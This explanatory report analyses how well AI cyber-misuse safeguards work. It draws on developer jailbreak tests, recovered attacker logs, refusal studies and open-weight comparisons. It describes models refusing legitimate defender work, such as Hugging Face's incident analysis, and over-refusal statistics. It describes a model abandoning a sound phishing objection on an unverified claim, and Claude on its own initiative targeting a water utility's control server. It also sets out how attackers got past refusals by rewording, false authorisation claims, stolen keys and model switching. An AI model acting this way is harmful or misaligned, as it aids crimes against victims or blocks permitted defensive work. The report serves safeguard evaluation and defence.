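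Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test, and OpenAI had not used these attackers in training. This result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the result on the fixed set of prompts, because an attacker that adapts can look for Astra's own weaknesses. It still applies only to the model without its outer safeguards. It also depends on the attacking model's ability, and a skilled person may find an approach that the model misses.

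Tests of agents have to judge what the model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI scores each run from 0, for clearly disallowed behaviour, to 1, for safe and permitted behaviour. Some test environments are artificial, while newer, more realistic ones start from records of real cyber-related use. OpenAI averages the scores over several sources, which is useful for tracking progress. However, the average could be good even if the model often misbehaves in one environment, which would be enough for an attacker to exploit.

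### What outside testers found

Expert testers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited cyber content for every malicious query that OpenAI supplied, including in long agent sessions.

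A universal jailbreak is the clearest case in which attempts are not independent. A model may refuse nearly every prohibited request until someone finds one, and then anyone who has the technique may get past the safeguards almost every time until the developer responds. An average refusal rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails at random from one with a single reusable weakness, though the second is far more useful to an organised group.

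AISI's result shows that experts could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, but not that ordinary criminals could. GPT-5.5 is also an older model, and OpenAI says it has improved its system's coverage of universal jailbreaks, beginning with GPT-5.6.

To test Astra's safeguards, OpenAI gave four private companies special access that showed which stage had blocked a request. This should have made the testers' job easier than an attacker's. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock behaviour that OpenAI means to block and to leave the model competent enough to do the forbidden task. The competence requirement is sensible, because a jailbreak that makes the model's answers useless is of little value to an attacker, but it also means that the testers may have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't count.

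OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added measures against them. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which attackers normally can't. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the model under attack. The search was extensive, but because the figure covers all of it, it doesn't show how much computing an attacker would need to find one jailbreak. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind.

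OpenAI ran previously reported jailbreaks on ExploitBench to check whether they still worked, and none produced a qualifying exploit. It also had the private companies use the benchmark to judge how much of Astra's skill survived a cyber jailbreak. Astra scores 100% on it with looser safeguards, so a large loss of skill would be easy to see. But the benchmark covers only exploiting flaws in one browser component, so it doesn't measure how well a jailbroken Astra would write phishing messages, explore a company's network or sort stolen files.

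## What recovered attacker logs show about refusals

Logs recovered from attackers show how models responded to people attacking real targets, whereas developers' tests use prompts written by testers or by other models. Agents such as Claude Code save their sessions on the computer where they run, so anyone who obtains those files can read what the attacker asked for, whether the model declined, what the attacker did next and whether the model then helped.

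Other evidence rarely covers that whole sequence. A victim's machine records the commands run on it, so a refused request leaves no trace there.

Most of the public evidence comes from four investigations. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* covers the attacker who broke into 14 companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found Claude conversations about break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Cisco Talos gathered logs from several attackers. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who mainly used the Chinese model DeepSeek.

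| Investigation | Attackers | Models or tools | Record | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS | One | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | More than 1,000 sessions | Ten policy blocks |
| Gambit Security | One person or a small group | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | 1,088 prompts in 34 Claude sessions | Repeated throughout the campaign |
| Cisco Talos | Several | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini | A "significant corpus" of prompt logs | Described case by case |
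| Unit 42 | One | Mainly DeepSeek | One long autonomous session, settings and scripts | None reported from DeepSeek; OpenAI says its models refused requests |

### Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions

OALABS counted nine policy blocks by Claude and one by Codex. The attacker did almost all the hacking through Claude, so the difference doesn't show that Codex was more permissive. The attacker got past most blocks by asking again.

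The attacker presented the work as an authorised security test, and attackers in the other investigations usually made a similar claim. According to Help Net Security, both models raised most of their blocks when the attacker turned to making money, which they often identified as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. The attacker's claim helps to explain this timing, because a genuine tester has no reason to sell the client's data.

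By then the attacker had broken in and taken the data. A refusal at that stage could still have spared a victim from extortion, but the attacker eventually got suggestions that included it.

The attacker got the advice despite the refusals, so the lack of any confirmed profit doesn't show that the refusals worked. The logs also cover only what went through the two agents, so they might not include a sale the attacker arranged elsewhere.

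Claude's policy blocks also stopped the researchers several times while they were building a program to analyse the logs. The safeguards could therefore react to the subject of cybercrime and still let most of an actual crime through. OALABS doesn't report how many requests its researchers made, so we can't tell whether Claude blocked them more often than the attacker.

### Why "under 1%" is not a refusal rate

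Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is less than 1%, but the logs don't show that the models refused fewer than 1% of malicious requests, partly because one session can include many requests. In the Mexican case, sessions averaged 32 prompts. If a model refused one prompt in every 32-prompt session, it would refuse only about 3% of prompts, even though every session included a refusal.

Some of the sessions may also have been harmless. The attacker used a copy of Claude that had belonged to a software developer, and its folders still held logs from the developer's website projects. OALABS gives "more than 1,000" as both the number of sessions it collected and the number of attacker sessions, so it is unclear whether it excluded the developer's work. The attacker also used Claude for personal chores.

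The count of ten refusals is also uncertain. OALABS counted recorded policy violations, but a model can instead decline in ordinary words, ask for proof of permission or provide only part of what the user wanted. Claude asked for evidence of authorisation in the Mexico case, and the count may omit any similar replies to the OALABS attacker.

The hardest problem is deciding which requests count as malicious. We now know that the attacker had no permission, so every request that served a break-in violated the developers' policies, even if it looked routine. But the models had to judge from the information available to them. Suppose the attacker made 30,000 requests and only 25 revealed a criminal purpose. If all ten blocks fell among those 25, the models would have refused 40% of the recognisably criminal requests and 0.03% of all requests. The first figure would show how well the models recognised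 obvious misuse, and the second how much they hindered the attacker.

All the sessions also come from one attacker, who kept using an approach that worked, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 sessions from 1,000 people would be. The logs can't be compared with OpenAI's jailbreak test either, because that test used newer models and disguised prompts.

Judging by the logs, the blocks were too few and too easy to get past to prevent break-ins at 14 companies, whatever the refusal rate was.

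### Refusal and compliance in the Mexican case

The Mexican attacks lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and affected nine government bodies, including the federal tax authority, several state governments and a water utility. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, says the 1,088 logged prompts led AI to carry out 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands executed remotely on the victims' systems.

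The evidence that the attacker used Claude is strong. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, agrees with Gambit that Claude did much of the technical work, although Dragos relied on material that Gambit had recovered.

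The extent of the theft is less certain. Gambit reported that the attacker took 195 million taxpayer records from the tax authority alone. But Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Public bodies have reasons to deny a breach, but Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings.

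#### Forty minutes

Claude initially warned the attacker about signs of malicious intent. It objected in particular to instructions to hide the activity, pointing out that legitimate testers need to document what they do. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude complied.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that getting past Claude's guardrails took 40 minutes. SOCRadar describes the same 40 minutes as the time from Claude's first refusal to the attacker running code on a live government server. If SOCRadar is right, that includes the time Claude spent writing and correcting the exploit, so the refusal delayed the attacker by less than 40 minutes. Either way, the delay was trivial in a campaign that lasted about two months.

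Claude kept refusing or resisting certain requests throughout the campaign, according to Gambit's report. Anthropic also says Claude occasionally refused after the attacks had begun. Portnox, a company that sells network access controls, adds that the attacker put significant effort into workarounds and abandoned some approaches entirely.

This is the best evidence in the four investigations that refusals hindered an attacker even when they did not stop the attack. It is hard to tell how much, because an abandoned approach matters little if the attacker reached the same server another way. The published summaries don't give the number of refusals or the time lost to them. Researchers with the full logs could estimate the effect by measuring how long each refusal delayed the task and counting the refused tasks the attacker never completed.

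#### Harm without a harmful request

At the water utility, Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment. It classified the server as a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation, and tried to guess the password with a large automated attack, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems.

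Anthropic prohibits attacks on critical infrastructure, but Claude's safeguards did not prevent this attempt, which failed because Claude couldn't guess the password. SOCRadar credits the utility's better patching and password practices with limiting the rest of the intrusion.

Dragos found that the attacker had not set out to reach industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. The attacker had told Claude to gather intelligence on the internal network, and Claude identified this server as important on its own. A count of refused prompts would not capture such a case, because a model working as an agent can take a harmful step that nobody specifically requested.

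#### What OpenAI's statement left out

OpenAI told reporters that it had identified the attacker's attempts to violate its policies and that its tools had refused to comply. But Gambit found that the attacker's software sent information from 305 of the tax authority's servers to GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 reports. According to Portnox, the reports assessed how useful each server would be for reaching other systems and set out possible attacks.

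Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may have been referring to other requests, and its model may have treated analyzing server data as ordinary technical work. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement would probably conclude that its models had not helped the attacker. A developer's statement that its model refused prohibited requests is best read as a claim about some requests, unless the developer says it covers all of them.

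### Objections that came late or didn't last

Cisco Talos reached the most general conclusion of the four. It found, across different models and platforms, that guardrails "did not provide much protection" and that most attackers persuaded the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Nick Biasini, one of the researchers, told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection".

In one case, a model objected to helping the operator of a denial-of-service attack when the operator already had the tools. Like the blocks that OALABS recorded, the objection came after the point when the model could have prevented the most harm. A refusal halfway through a project prevents much less harm than one at the start, but a test score would count them equally.

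In another case, a model refused an attacker's request, and the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. The first model's safeguard worked as its developer intended but did not prevent the result. A developer that looked only at its own records could count this attacker as stopped.

In the clearest example of an objection that didn't last, an operator wanted to send messages about an "account update" to tens of millions of addresses. The model correctly objected that the recipients had probably never had an account and that the messages were close to phishing. The operator then made an unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and the model reversed its position and wrote that the ethical problem had disappeared.

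The model also had evidence against the operator's claim, since the dataset names pointed to other companies' customers. It dismissed this evidence by suggesting that the names were only internal labels, an excuse the operator had not offered. A test that scored only the model's first answer would have counted this conversation as a success for the safeguards.

The operator still ran into trouble after the model agreed to help. Email authentication failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. The model spent much of its time fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

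Talos's cases show that such failures happen with several products, but they are weaker evidence of how often the failures happen. "Most" attackers could mean most of a small group. The corpus also includes many people doing vulnerability research or looking for flaws to report for a reward. Some of that work may have been legitimate, so a model that helped with it did not necessarily fail.

### How much the attacker's skill mattered

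Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they gained once a model agreed to help. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but they struggled to improve them or turn them into an effective operation. Advanced users built complex systems, which Axios reports included automated searches for zero-days.

One French-speaking attacker falls between these groups. Talos considered them a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator. They used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into a system for collecting login details. The system collected information from 54 of the 9,180 targets on its list, or about 0.6%. The code was unreliable and some features did not work as described, but an attacker who can try thousands of targets does not need a high success rate.

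Talos recovered this attacker's instructions for the AI, the tools and their output, but no conversations. The case therefore shows what the attacker achieved with AI, but not whether a model ever refused. In a different case, an attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. The attacker had AI agents on several servers, but the recovered conversations did not link AI to the mining tools. If Talos had found only the servers, it might have credited AI with work the attacker did without it.

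Talos's finding about skill is plausible but partly circular. The researchers judged skill mainly from the attackers' prompts, code and results, so someone who produced an impressive system was likely to be rated skilled. RAND's trial avoided this problem by sorting participants by skill before they began. The OALABS attacker also doesn't fit the finding well, because the researchers considered this person inexperienced and the break-ins still succeeded. The 14 companies may have been easy targets.

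Skill probably also changes how much a refusal matters. A novice may have to abandon an attack if the model refuses to write code they can't write themselves, while an expert can write the code or find another model. Two attackers could therefore face the same refusal rate but lose very different amounts of time.

### An attacker whom OpenAI refused

Of the four cases, Unit 42's reflects best on the safeguards. The attacker tried Claude Code and Codex but ran the autonomous attacks with DeepSeek through an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies. After further attempts, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings with the company.

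The autonomous attacks failed because the installations the agent found didn't meet its exploits' requirements, not because DeepSeek refused to help. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent received one task, and Unit 42 found no further instructions. The agent tried to exploit a published flaw in one product, but the only vulnerable installation it found lacked the settings the exploit needed. It then compared ten product families and chose another target. It found three vulnerable installations of that product, but the exploit needed access without a login, and none of them allowed it.

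The targets' settings prevented these break-ins, though Unit 42 thinks they came close to succeeding. The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems belonging to others. OpenAI's refusals may have denied the attacker a better autonomous agent, but they did not protect these victims.

#### Whether refusals pushed the attacker to DeepSeek

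The recovered files provide little support for Unit 42's suggestion that Western developers' controls "likely" led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. The Claude Code history has ten entries from three sessions. They are connection tests, model checks and an installation request, so they include no attack for Claude to refuse. The attacker had also turned off storage of Codex's responses, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. If Unit 42 is right, the refusals made a real difference, because they left the attacker with a tool that failed.

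The attacker could have preferred DeepSeek for other reasons, such as price or convenience. They connected to it directly but reached Claude and Codex through an intermediary service. OpenAI's account of its refusals fits Unit 42's explanation, but it doesn't show why the attacker chose DeepSeek.

Codex may also have helped with some of the successful attacks. The attacker had given it full access to the folders used for developing exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable", but could not verify that Codex did any of the work. OpenAI's statement covers requests that violated its policies, and in Mexico a similar statement was consistent with a model giving the attacker extensive help.

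The disabled account is firmer evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had some effect. OpenAI knew about the refusals and the disabled account, but neither appeared in the conversations that Unit 42 recovered, which shows that an attacker's own files can be incomplete.

### Who is missing from the logs

Researchers found all of these logs because something went wrong for the attacker. Gambit, for example, found the attacker's conversations in publicly accessible material. In a report on two campaigns in Latin America, Unit 42 describes attackers who left their prompt history and scripts exposed. It calls these mistakes the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers. Researchers who rely on such mistakes will usually miss attackers who secure their servers and delete their files.

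People who gave up after a refusal are even less likely to appear in recovered logs. Suppose 100 people try to use a model for an attack. 60 of them stop after one session because of a refusal, and the other 40 run 25 sessions each. Those 40 people account for 1,000 of the 1,060 sessions, or 94%. In a random sample of the sessions, the safeguards would appear to fail almost every time, even though they stopped 60% of the people.

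The real gap could be larger because researchers don't find sessions at random. Someone who stops after the first refusal leaves no hacked server, stolen data or victims for investigators to notice. People who expect a refusal and never ask leave no log. The logs are therefore good evidence that safeguards can fail against persistent attackers, but we can't tell from them what share of would-be attackers the safeguards stop.

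Recovered logs come disproportionately from careless attackers, so they may overstate how often models refuse. The competition that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that refusals mostly hinder people with little experience of using AI for security. If so, careful and experienced attackers may meet fewer refusals than the people whose logs researchers recover. The logs also leave out people whom refusals deterred, which distorts the results in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

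Agents may also expose attackers who are otherwise careful. In the DeepSeek case, the attacker had limited what Codex stored and emptied some folders after use. The agent then set up a file server in the wrong folder, which made the whole workspace public. As attackers hand more work to agents, such accidents could give researchers a sample less skewed toward careless attackers.

Recovered logs are also slow to reach the public. OALABS wrote in June 2026 about models that were at least a generation old, and GPT-4.1, which the Mexican attacker used, was older still. Anthropic said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had new probes that could disrupt misuse. The sessions that OALABS and Gambit described did not test those probes or the safeguards that OpenAI later built for GPT-6 Astra.

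Only AI developers can see most of the people who stopped after a refusal. A developer could follow every account that received a cybersecurity refusal and publish how many stopped, how many tried again and how many eventually got what they wanted. It would still have to separate attackers from legitimate users, and it could not tell whether someone who stopped had abandoned the attack or moved to another model. Comparing its records with logs recovered from attackers' machines could show how often people switch models.

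## Why prohibited use gets through and what the remedies cost

To stop more attackers, a developer needs to know why they get past its safeguards, because each cause calls for a different remedy with its own drawbacks.

### Permission that a model cannot check

A penetration tester and a criminal may send a model the same request, although only the tester has the system owner's permission. Researchers at OALABS recovered the logs of the attacker who broke into 14 companies. They had noticed the same problem years earlier in a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware gang. They write that in many cases the only difference between a legitimate test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report, and they doubt that even people can reliably tell the two apart.

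This explains only part of what Claude did for the attacker. In one session, the attacker described as security research a question about how much ransom the data stolen from several companies might bring in. Claude ranked the companies by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine". A genuine tester would have little use for such a ranking, so the request itself contained a sign of misuse that Claude failed to detect.

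A user's claim to have permission is good evidence only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. The OALABS attacker described every request as part of an authorised test. Honest users may mention permission much less often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The paper's percentages imply that only about 6% of these requests mentioned authorisation.

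Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the mention itself seems to have made refusal more likely. However, the researchers apparently reworded only requests that models had refused, and models might have accepted some of those on a second try without the change.

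The same claim seems to have helped the attacker and hurt the students. Persistence may be one reason, since the attacker reworded refused requests and tried again, while the study covered single exchanges. The models also differed, since Campbell and colleagues used ones from 2024. Whatever the reason, developers can't solve the problem by training models to trust or distrust the claim, because anyone can type it or leave it out. The model needs evidence from outside the conversation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's verified access programmes are meant to provide.

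### The dispute over stricter refusal

Developers could also make models refuse more. The OALABS researchers oppose this because they think it would hurt defenders more than attackers. According to Help Net Security, they believe attackers can turn to older or less restrictive models. One of the researchers, a professional reverse engineer, writes that safeguards have often blocked his own legitimate work. That gives him relevant experience, but also a personal interest in looser rules.

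The argument for stricter refusals is that they can be useful even if some attackers get around them. OpenAI has already trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse far more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol did. An attacker who meets more refusals has to spend more time, risk attracting the developer's attention or switch to another model. Switching may be a real loss. Axios reports that the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos collected used mostly closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. They presumably found these models better or more convenient. But they chose them while the safeguards were easy to get past, so we can't tell from that choice what they would do if the safeguards were strict.

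A developer can set stricter limits for some users than for others. OpenAI reserves a stricter version of its cyber policy for accounts it considers high-risk, so most of the burden falls on a small group. This is a better compromise than refusing more requests from all users, if OpenAI can identify the right accounts.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare the harm that extra refusals prevent with the legitimate work they obstruct. They have hardly any evidence of prevented harm, because attackers who give up leave few traces, but they have more evidence of obstructed work.

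### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after OpenAI's test agents had broken into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

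The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own computers. AI analysis let them finish in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face didn't say how long the blocked requests had delayed the work, and the delay may have been short. But few companies could have replaced the model so easily, since hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business.

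Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to check it, before an incident happens. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the organisation.

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 12.2% of the 2,390 requests from defenders in the competition. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs, the task that caused trouble at Hugging Face. The students' logs may have contained less attack code, and newer services have added classifiers outside the model.

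These rates probably overstate outright refusal, because the researchers also counted vague answers that avoided useful detail. The most striking rate, 50%, was for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a mention of authorisation, but judging by the paper's other percentages, there were only about ten of these. The study is good evidence that models obstructed legitimate defence in 2024, but it doesn't show how often current models do so.

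Cisco Talos calls this obstruction *The safety penalty* and advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. It suggests using software that automatically passes refused requests to a less restricted model the team controls, though the team then has to maintain two systems and supply its own safeguards. It also suggests that organisations in the same industry could pay for a shared model, but they might all need it at once during a widespread attack.

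Attackers also face some of this penalty, so Cisco Talos goes too far when it writes that they face none. The attacker in the Mexican case abandoned some approaches after Claude resisted, and OpenAI disabled an account that it linked to the attacker in Unit 42's investigation. But attackers can choose when to attack, while a defender may need an answer in the middle of the night.

### Why most flags can be wrong

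Even if a filter rarely makes mistakes, most of the requests it flags can be honest, because honest requests greatly outnumber malicious ones. In a hypothetical case where 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would be wrong about roughly 92% of the requests it flags.

Out of a million requests, 1,000 are malicious, and the filter flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of its flags that are right is

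900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. If the developer banned an account after every flag, and each flag came from a different account, it would ban about 11 honest users for every attacker.

Catching more attackers hardly changes this. Even if the filter caught 99% of malicious requests, only about 9% of the requests it flagged would be malicious. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests for half of its flags to be correct.

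The developer could instead send every flagged request to a second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 89% of the requests flagged by both would be malicious. The two checks together would catch only 81% of the attackers, because each one misses some. The checks may also make the same mistakes. For example, both would probably have flagged Hugging Face's logs, which contained real attack code.

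The filter's accuracy also depends on the proportion of requests that are malicious. Among accounts where 1 request in 100 is malicious, about 48% of the original filter's flags would be correct. This supports OpenAI's decision to use stricter limits for accounts it already suspects.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the developer does next. A short pause is a nuisance, but a ban during an incident could be serious. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even some with no direct connection to cybersecurity. It expected "more friction than we ultimately intend", so it had accepted some disruption in return for stronger protection at launch.

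### Stolen access

Bans and identity checks apply to accounts, and some attackers use other people's accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, which let software use someone's account. The activist searched for keys that owners had accidentally exposed online, then switched between them so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' own.

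The targets included European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party members and donors, and student applications, some from minors. With Claude's help, the activist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

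An identity check would have identified each key's owner rather than the activist using it. A ban would have cut off the owner, and the activist could have switched to another key. Using many keys also makes suspicious patterns harder to detect. If an attacker spread 300 suspicious requests evenly over 30 keys, each account would contain only ten, mixed in with the owner's legitimate requests.

The OALABS attacker's copy of Claude was stolen too. Someone broke into its owner's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it two weeks later. Help Net Security adds that the attacker had archived other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests a habit.

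#### The search for a pre-release model

The Russian-speaking criminal behind GTG-50020 wanted access to a model that Anthropic had not released. The attacker had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies, and had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. They then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing the company's access keys for several AI providers, and immediately ran attacks on them.

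Another campaign targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the pre-release Claude model and that all of them failed. This is evidence that restricting access can work, although only Anthropic could see whether the attempts failed. The case also shows that when a developer gives a model only to a few trusted partners, those partners become targets, and the weakest may be much easier to break into than the developer.

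#### Protecting the keys

Frequent key replacement limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. In another of Anthropic's cases, affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. The weekly replacement that Anthropic requires of verified users would have cut this to seven days at most, unless the thieves had stolen the new key as well. Anthropic describes a case of such repeated theft, in which software from a fake AI service stayed on victims' computers and collected their new login details after they had reset the old ones.

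Customers have to protect their own keys, and many don't know that they have exposed one. Refusals and classifiers don't have this weakness, because they work the same way whoever holds the key. But they bring back the problem of false alarms.

### Switching to open-weight models

An attacker can avoid a developer's account checks altogether by running an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how much capability such an attacker would give up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well:

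| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones range | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Based on the better of the two models, AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models.

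Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few retries. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### What a lag of 4 to 7 months is worth

AISI earlier estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold over a 4-month lag (2^(4/4.7)) and 2.8-fold over a 7-month lag (2^(7/4.7)). An attacker limited to open-weight models could expect them to handle tasks roughly a third to a little over half as long as the leading models can. That is a real handicap for an ambitious attack but may not matter for an easy one.

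Refusals therefore mainly delay attackers, and only for attacks that open-weight models can't yet carry out. The OALABS attacker started using Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The open-weight models that AISI tested didn't match Opus 4.5 on separate tasks until about April, or on ranges until June. In June, the researchers argued that less restricted models could probably do the same work, and AISI's results by then broadly supported them. In February, though, stricter refusals might have left the attacker with a noticeably weaker tool.

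The estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months may not apply to the most capable models. If it did, open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

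It is also unclear how many attackers switch models when refused or banned. Talos found one who moved to an uncensored model after a refusal. It also says that state-sponsored groups "simply moved" to models they ran themselves after developers banned them, but gives no example. Switching doesn't guarantee success. Unit 42 studied autonomous attacks with DeepSeek, and all of them failed.

A government could try to prevent substitution by restricting the release of capable open-weight models. It would have to act before the release, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Such restrictions would also affect defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model AISI had tested, to investigate its break-in.

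Talos argues that open-weight models have nearly caught up and that defenders who accept a closed model's restrictions no longer get much in return. AISI's results don't fully support this, because the lag was still several months and Mythos Preview was already well ahead of the models that GLM-5.2 matched. Defenders who can use the newest closed models have a head start in finding and fixing flaws. Defenders lose that head start if the models refuse to help or if the flaws are left unfixed.

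### No reported attacks with Fable or Mythos

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and points to safeguards that "greatly reduce" the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. If the safeguards are the reason, they are an important success, because these are Anthropic's most capable models. At least three other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

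Limited access could also explain the absence of attacks, since few people would be able to misuse the model. This explanation may fit Mythos better than Fable, because Hugging Face's team reportedly reached Fable through a commercial service, so at least some ordinary customers could use it. Anthropic also reports one case in which someone used a Fable or Mythos-class model for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers. At least one person who intended to break the rules therefore got access.

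Attackers also had little time to start using Mythos Preview, which appeared in April and so existed for at most five of the nine months. Criminals may keep using tools they know, and the older Claude models still worked for them.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It banned the accounts behind the Mexican attacks only after Gambit Security had found the conversations, and OALABS learned of the 14 break-ins from the owner of a hacked server. Suppose Anthropic detects half of all campaigns, each independently. If five campaigns had used these models, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3% (0.5^5). With two campaigns, it would be 25%. Finding nothing is therefore fair evidence against widespread misuse, but weak evidence against a few careful attackers. It is even weaker if those attackers used stolen keys, because these could hide every campaign in the same way.

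The blocked requests at Hugging Face give some support to Anthropic's explanation because they suggest that Fable's safeguards react to attack material. In that case, however, the safeguards blocked a victim. Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether safeguards or short exposure is the better explanation by publishing how many people used each model and how often it detected misuse per 1,000 accounts. A much lower rate for Fable than for Opus in the same months would make safeguards the more convincing explanation.

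### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

So far, the public has mostly had to rely on developers' own claims about how well their safeguards work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand evidence. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks of their products, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

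On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that they concerned potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

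#### Whether it compares promises with conduct

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains the test for deception that the agency has used since 1984. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's decisions. To apply this test to AI safety, investigators would need a company's public claims and its internal records, and the FTC has reportedly asked for both.

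The FTC has made such a comparison before. According to the law firm Benesch, Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written content as 98% accurate, but the FTC concluded that the true figure was 53% and proposed an order requiring Workado to stop making the claim.

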